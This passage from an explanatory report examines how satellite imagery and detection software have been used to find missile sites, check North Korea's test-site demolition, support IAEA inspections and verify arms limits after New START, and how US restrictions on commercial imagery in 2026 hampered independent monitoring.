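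Both groups scored about 90 percent on a measure called F1, which combines the share of real sites a person finds with the share of their picks that are correct. The novices found 86 percent of the sites, and 95 percent of their picks were correct. The students searching unaided also found two sites missing from the public list the researchers started with, and most of the people using the software found them too.

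The 42 minutes covers only the human work. The computers needed about 13 hours to scan the area, after nearly a day of preparing and training the network. The list also omitted one of the 16 real sites. The network had detected it with near certainty, but the merging step discarded it because it had no other detections beside it.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the Missouri candidates was real, a lower rate than in the invented North Korean example. This hardly mattered, because the novices needed little more than a second to check each one for a ring of launch pads. A road into a North Korean valley is harder to judge. It could lead to a tunnel, a mine or a half-built dam, and an analyst might need several sharp images to tell which.

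Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) improved on the 2017 results in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*. They searched the same coast with a newer network and 101 training examples. This time the list of candidates was shorter, at 354, and included all 16 sites. The team then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. Combining the detectors' results cut the error rate by more than 85 percent without losing a real site. Current software could probably do better.

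A highly accurate detector can still make many mistakes in a large search, because almost every square it checks is empty. Cannaday and colleagues calculated that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery. Over an area the size of North Korea, the same rate would produce more than a million errors.

### The silos near Yumen

The Center seems to have made its largest discovery of these years without detection software. In June 2021 it announced that China was building a field of silos for intercontinental missiles in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Warrick (2021), in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos in Its Western Desert*, counted 119 nearly identical construction sites. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, put the number at 120.

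Decker Eveleth found the missile sites by "scouring commercial satellite images" as a fellow at the Center, according to Middlebury. Lendon reported for CNN that the researchers compared new images with those from the previous four months. Lewis and Eveleth did not mention detection software in their account. Planet did not mention it either in its press release, which appears in Sensors and Systems' *Planet’s Commercial Satellite Imagery Data Reveals Critical Geopolitical Developments* (2021), although it sold such software and had good reason to advertise it. None of them says outright that Eveleth searched only by eye, but he most likely did.

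Eveleth knew what to look for, having already worked with Lewis and David La Boon on a study of how China's missile forces are organised. China had put the same kind of shelter over silos at its Jilantai training area, where parts of a silo were visible outside. Such shelters hide the details of the work from satellites and protect it from cold and sandstorms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, but at Yumen they made the silos easier to recognise.

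Planet's daily images mattered as much as the analyst because they covered the whole field and were just sharp enough to show the shelters, which stood about 3 kilometres apart. The field covers about 1,800 square kilometres, and a typical high-resolution image covers about 80, so an analyst would have needed at least 23 such images to see the whole pattern.

An automatic alert for new construction, like the one the Center proposed after the Dawadmi test, might have found the field sooner. Construction began in March 2020, although most of it took place after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth at first put the start after February and corrected themselves when they looked more closely at older images.

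The discovery also has outside support, which the North Korean candidates lack. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found a second silo field a few weeks later, and US Strategic Command then "all but confirmed" what the commercial images had shown, according to Good Authority.

### Common targets and rare ones

The Yumen shelters would have suited a trained detector because, like the Chinese air-defence sites, there were many of them, they looked alike, and they stood out from the land around them. Similarity matters as well as number, since the Missouri team managed with 94 examples that shared a layout the software could learn. With 18 bases in 18 different valleys, a network could easily learn what the valleys look like instead of the bases, and there would be few other bases to test it on to discover the mistake.

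Nuclear facilities present a similar difficulty. Avalos (2023), working with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that standard deep learning picked up some useful features but had too little data to classify the facilities. Most had unique features that set them apart from other buildings. Avalos thought few-shot methods, which are designed to learn from a handful of examples, looked promising.

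Researchers could also follow the Missouri team's later work and look for parts of missile sites instead of whole sites. North Korea has few known missile bases, but it may have many more tunnel entrances and guarded gates to train a detector on. Finding these would not prove that a valley contains a missile base either, since mines also have tunnels, but it could help analysts decide which of several hundred valleys to examine first.

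## Could these tools verify that a country keeps its commitments?

Verifying that a country keeps its commitments takes more than finding a site. An analyst who starts from satellite images has to notice a change, identify the facility, and then judge what it is for and whether it breaks a commitment.

Software could show that the base at Dawadmi had grown, but people had to identify the missile plant there, and they did not find clear evidence of production until 2021. None of this showed a broken commitment, because no treaty forbids Saudi Arabia to make ballistic missiles. If any promise was at stake, it was China's. In November 2000, Beijing said it would not help other countries develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. To judge whether China kept that promise, an investigator would have to know who supplied the plant and how far its missiles could carry a given weight.

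In the Center's satellite projects, software mainly helped people notice changes and narrow down where to look. The University of Missouri's network went further and identified air-defence sites. People still had to judge what a site was for, and they could disagree for years, as they did over Kangson.

*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives an example of the knowledge this takes. It examines the CFR-600, a pair of Chinese reactors that can produce more plutonium than they consume. Liquid sodium cools these reactors, so the lack of a steam plume over the reactor building is little evidence that they are shut down, though an analyst used to other power stations might look for one. Krawec relied instead on water flowing out of the site, and concluded that at least one reactor was probably operating.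 The images could not show whether China wanted the plutonium for weapons or for fuel.

### Radar at Punggye-ri

The Center came closest to checking a promise at Punggye-ri, where North Korea had tested six nuclear devices. In April 2018 North Korea announced that it would close the site, and the next month it blew up tunnels and buildings in front of invited journalists. The Center and Airbus compared radar images of the site after the last test and again after the demolition.

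The test took place on 3 September 2017. Hanham and colleagues compared radar images from 26 August and 6 September. They found that about 85 acres of Mount Mantap, the area of a square nearly 600 metres on each side, had dropped by several metres. They could not measure the drop exactly because trees of different heights cover the mountain.

To examine the demolition, Airbus used radar images from 17 and 28 May 2018. (The Center's paper misprints the year of the second image as 2017.) Its software compared the images in two ways. One was amplitude change detection, which looks for places where the radar echo has become stronger or weaker. A demolished building, for example, no longer returns a strong echo.

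The other method, coherence change detection, uses the phase of the echoes, which is the point in its cycle each wave has reached when it returns. The satellite's waves are about 3.1 centimetres long. If the ground moves 1.55 centimetres away from the satellite, the round trip grows by a whole wavelength, so even a much smaller movement shifts the phase.

For each small group of pixels, the software checks whether the phases all shifted by a similar amount. Suppose four pixels have equally strong echoes. If their phases shift by 10, 12, 9 and 11 degrees, their coherence is nearly 1, which suggests the surface has kept its shape. If the shifts are 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees, they cancel out and the coherence is 0. Digging or an explosion can have this effect, but so can wind, because leaves and branches do not return to exactly the same positions.

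In the result, Airbus coloured vanished echoes red, new ones green, and areas of low coherence yellow. Hanham and colleagues could clearly see the demolished buildings and the displaced ground at the entrances to the west and south tunnels. The evidence of explosions at the entrances was much more obvious than in ordinary images. But because of the trees, the researchers could not accurately measure any explosion deeper inside, and the journalists had not been able to enter the tunnels to check.

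The software compared signals automatically using fixed formulas, so this was not machine learning. The comparison confirmed that North Korea had destroyed what the journalists saw it destroy, but not that the site was permanently unusable. In June 2022 the IAEA reported signs that North Korea had reopened one of the tunnels.

### Complementary access

Satellite images can be more useful where inspectors have a right to follow them up. States can choose to add the IAEA's Additional Protocol to their basic inspection agreements, which lets the agency request "complementary access" to more places, including uranium mines. Liu and colleagues wrote that inspectors can use this access to investigate possible undeclared nuclear material or to resolve inconsistencies between what a state declares and what it produces. They thought satellite data could alert the agency to a possible violation or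 help it decide whether to request access.

Suppose a state declares that a mill produces 100 tonnes of uranium a year. An analyst estimates from the size of the mill's tanks that it could process 1,000 tonnes of ore a day. If the ore is 0.1 percent uranium and the mill runs 300 days a year, it could produce up to 300 tonnes. The gap is a reason to ask questions, but the mill may have been running at a third of its capacity.

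Liu and colleagues suggested that thermal images could help show whether a mill is working, since machinery, heated buildings and fresh waste are warmer than their surroundings. They also reported that these images can be misread. Near Fuzhou, in China, a steep south-facing hillside warmed by the sun looked like a source of heat, and sheet metal can appear colder than it is. The thermal images then available to the public were also coarse, with pixels at least 60 metres wide.

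A researcher who gets a false alarm loses some time and perhaps the price of an image. If software flagged 40 mines in one country, the researcher could buy a sharp picture of each at $300, or about $12,000 in total. If one was an undeclared uranium mine and the other 39 were copper mines, which look much like uranium mines, the IAEA would raise 39 mistaken suspicions by going straight to the government about all 40. Under the protocol, the agency normally gives a state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, so each mistake could start a formal exchange and take up inspectors' time. The government might also become less willing to cooperate when the agency had a better reason to ask.

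A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no site exists. At some uranium mines, operators dissolve the ore underground and pump the solution up through narrow boreholes. Liu and colleagues warned that these mines have few features visible from above and are easy to conceal. A program trained on open pits would probably miss them. States may also try to mislead image classifiers.

The Center's researchers hoped machine learning would make the search for undeclared mines faster and more accurate, but did not expect it to replace traditional sources and methods.

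The IAEA has been developing machine learning for a more controlled task, reviewing footage from its surveillance cameras in declared nuclear facilities. The state has already accepted the cameras, which are fixed, and inspectors know what the containers and equipment look like. Software can pick out frames that may show something important for an inspector to judge. Public sources are less clear about how far the agency uses machine learning on satellite images.

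### Counting weapons after New START

Interest in remote verification has grown with the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on those weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Talks that month raised the possibility that both countries would keep to the old limits, but it was unclear whether that would include any verification.

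A few months earlier, in *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) had proposed an interim agreement that would rely on satellites. They thought it would be easier to negotiate because Russia opposes regular on-site inspections. Under this arrangement, which they call "cooperative technical means", each country would declare its weapons and help the other's satellites see them.

| Weapons to check | What the inspected country would do | What could remain uncertain |
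|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | open selected silos as a satellite passes | whether a silo holds a missile, if the image is too coarse |
| Heavy bombers | paint an identifying code on each aircraft | whether software has counted every aircraft |
| Mobile launchers | mark launchers and expose them at their bases | the total number, because launchers move |
| Warheads | uncover the front of a selected missile | whether each object is a nuclear warhead or a decoy |

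They would use AI mainly to count bombers. Radar satellites would watch an air base in any weather, and software would detect, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky was clear, a sharper optical satellite would read the codes. They illustrate the idea with 2020 radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, in which software marked aeroplanes and helicopters.

Checking a declared number of aircraft is easier than finding an unknown base in North Korea, because the inspectors would know where to look and what the aircraft looked like. New START counted each heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, whatever it actually carried. With a rule like that, inspectors can check a limit without judging what a particular aircraft is for.

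Even so, one count would prove little. Suppose a country truthfully declares 20 bombers, all of them are parked in the open, and the software has a 95 percent chance of detecting each one, independent of the others. It would find all 20 on only about 36 percent of satellite passes (0.95 to the 20th power), so most counts would come up short even though the country hadn't cheated. Inspectors would need to combine many passes, and Morić and Korda likewise expect to look for inconsistencies over a long period.

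Timing matters more for missiles. Morić and Korda cite an estimate from Sandia National Laboratories that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into a silo takes about 12 hours. A satellite that passed once every 24 hours would miss half of these loadings if they started at random times, and a country could improve its odds of avoiding detection by checking when the satellite was due. Both sides would therefore need images more often than every 12 hours. Morić and Korda say simulations show that commercial satellites could together provide images that often.

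Morić and Korda also cite a January 2025 assessment by the US State Department's arms control bureau, made almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The bureau had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can reveal major violations without inspectors. It is good evidence for the methods available to the American government, which include secret satellites and other intelligence, but weaker evidence for commercial images or AI.

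In one commercial image with 30-centimetre resolution, five bumps in a submarine's open missile tubes could have been either missile canisters or protective seals. Nuclear-capable B-52 bombers have small fins that other B-52s lack, but each fin is about 30 centimetres long, roughly one pixel in the best ordinary commercial images. American spy satellites can take pictures at least three times as sharp.

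They concede that satellites would at first be less likely than on-site inspections to catch violations, and that small-scale cheating would remain possible. But they argue that inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and that a country's refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of trouble. Satellites could give the other side a reason to ask for an explanation, much as they could for the IAEA.

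The proposal needs political consent, which it may not get. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification, including satellites, but CSIS's *A New Era* points out that this protection expired with the treaty. CSIS worries that Russia could become more disruptive in space, and cites an American intelligence report that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites.

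The debate has continued since the treaty expired. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, announced an online event for 26 October 2026 called *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring*.

### When companies withhold images

Morić and Korda saw another advantage in commercial images, which a government could publish as evidence of a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can do. But suppliers can hold images back, as the main American ones did with pictures of the Middle East in 2026.

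The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. On 6 March Planet announced a 96-hour delay for new images of Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not of Iran. It cited the safety of people on the ground and did not say whether the American government had asked for the delay, according to an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Four days later Planet extended the delay to two weeks and applied it to all of Iran, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026).

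On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to do this. Planet applied the hold to images from about 8 March onwards and said it would release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted access but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

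The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the images to target American and allied forces. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), reported no evidence that Iran had used images from any American supplier, and noted that Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, then at the Center and later at FPRI, told CJR that he understood the concern about targeting, but thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted that an indefinite hold was necessary. He guessed that the hold had more to do with embarrassing revelations about the war.

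A request from the American government was enough for Planet, which describes defence and intelligence as the fastest-growing part of its business. Since 1992, American satellite companies have needed licences that allow the government to order them to withhold images for national security, a power known as "shutter control". According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power.

Independent researchers could still do some work. The *Washington Post* studied damage at American bases using 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, and checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, as Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Others bought pictures from Airbus or used free radar data. But reporters told CJR they had dropped stories because they lacked Planet's images. One investigator said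 the loss was worst in the first three days after a strike, when accounts still conflicted.

Long gaps also weaken automatic change detection. Planet restored its Middle East images around the start of July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), nearly four months after the hold's starting date. Without those months' images, a program could compare only the last picture before the gap with the first one after it. It might still detect a new building, but not the order of the work, and it could miss a burn scar that had faded. A two-week delay would barely affect a study of a growing mine but could make a warning about a missile launch useless. The former Center analysts' survey of Iranian missile sites had to wait for the hold to end.

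Planet was restricting images again by November. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that the new limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a *New York Times* opinion video warning that the restrictions would hinder monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. It also reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

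A country negotiating with the United States would have reason to be wary of images that Washington could ask a company to withhold. It could use its own satellites or buy images elsewhere, but Washington can put pressure on foreign suppliers too. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that in July, after an American request, the European Union began delaying Sentinel images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours. A day's delay would not matter to a test like the one at Dawadmi, but that test relied on the Landsat programme, whose future is uncertain. CJR reported that the Trump administration had defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial companies could take over the work.
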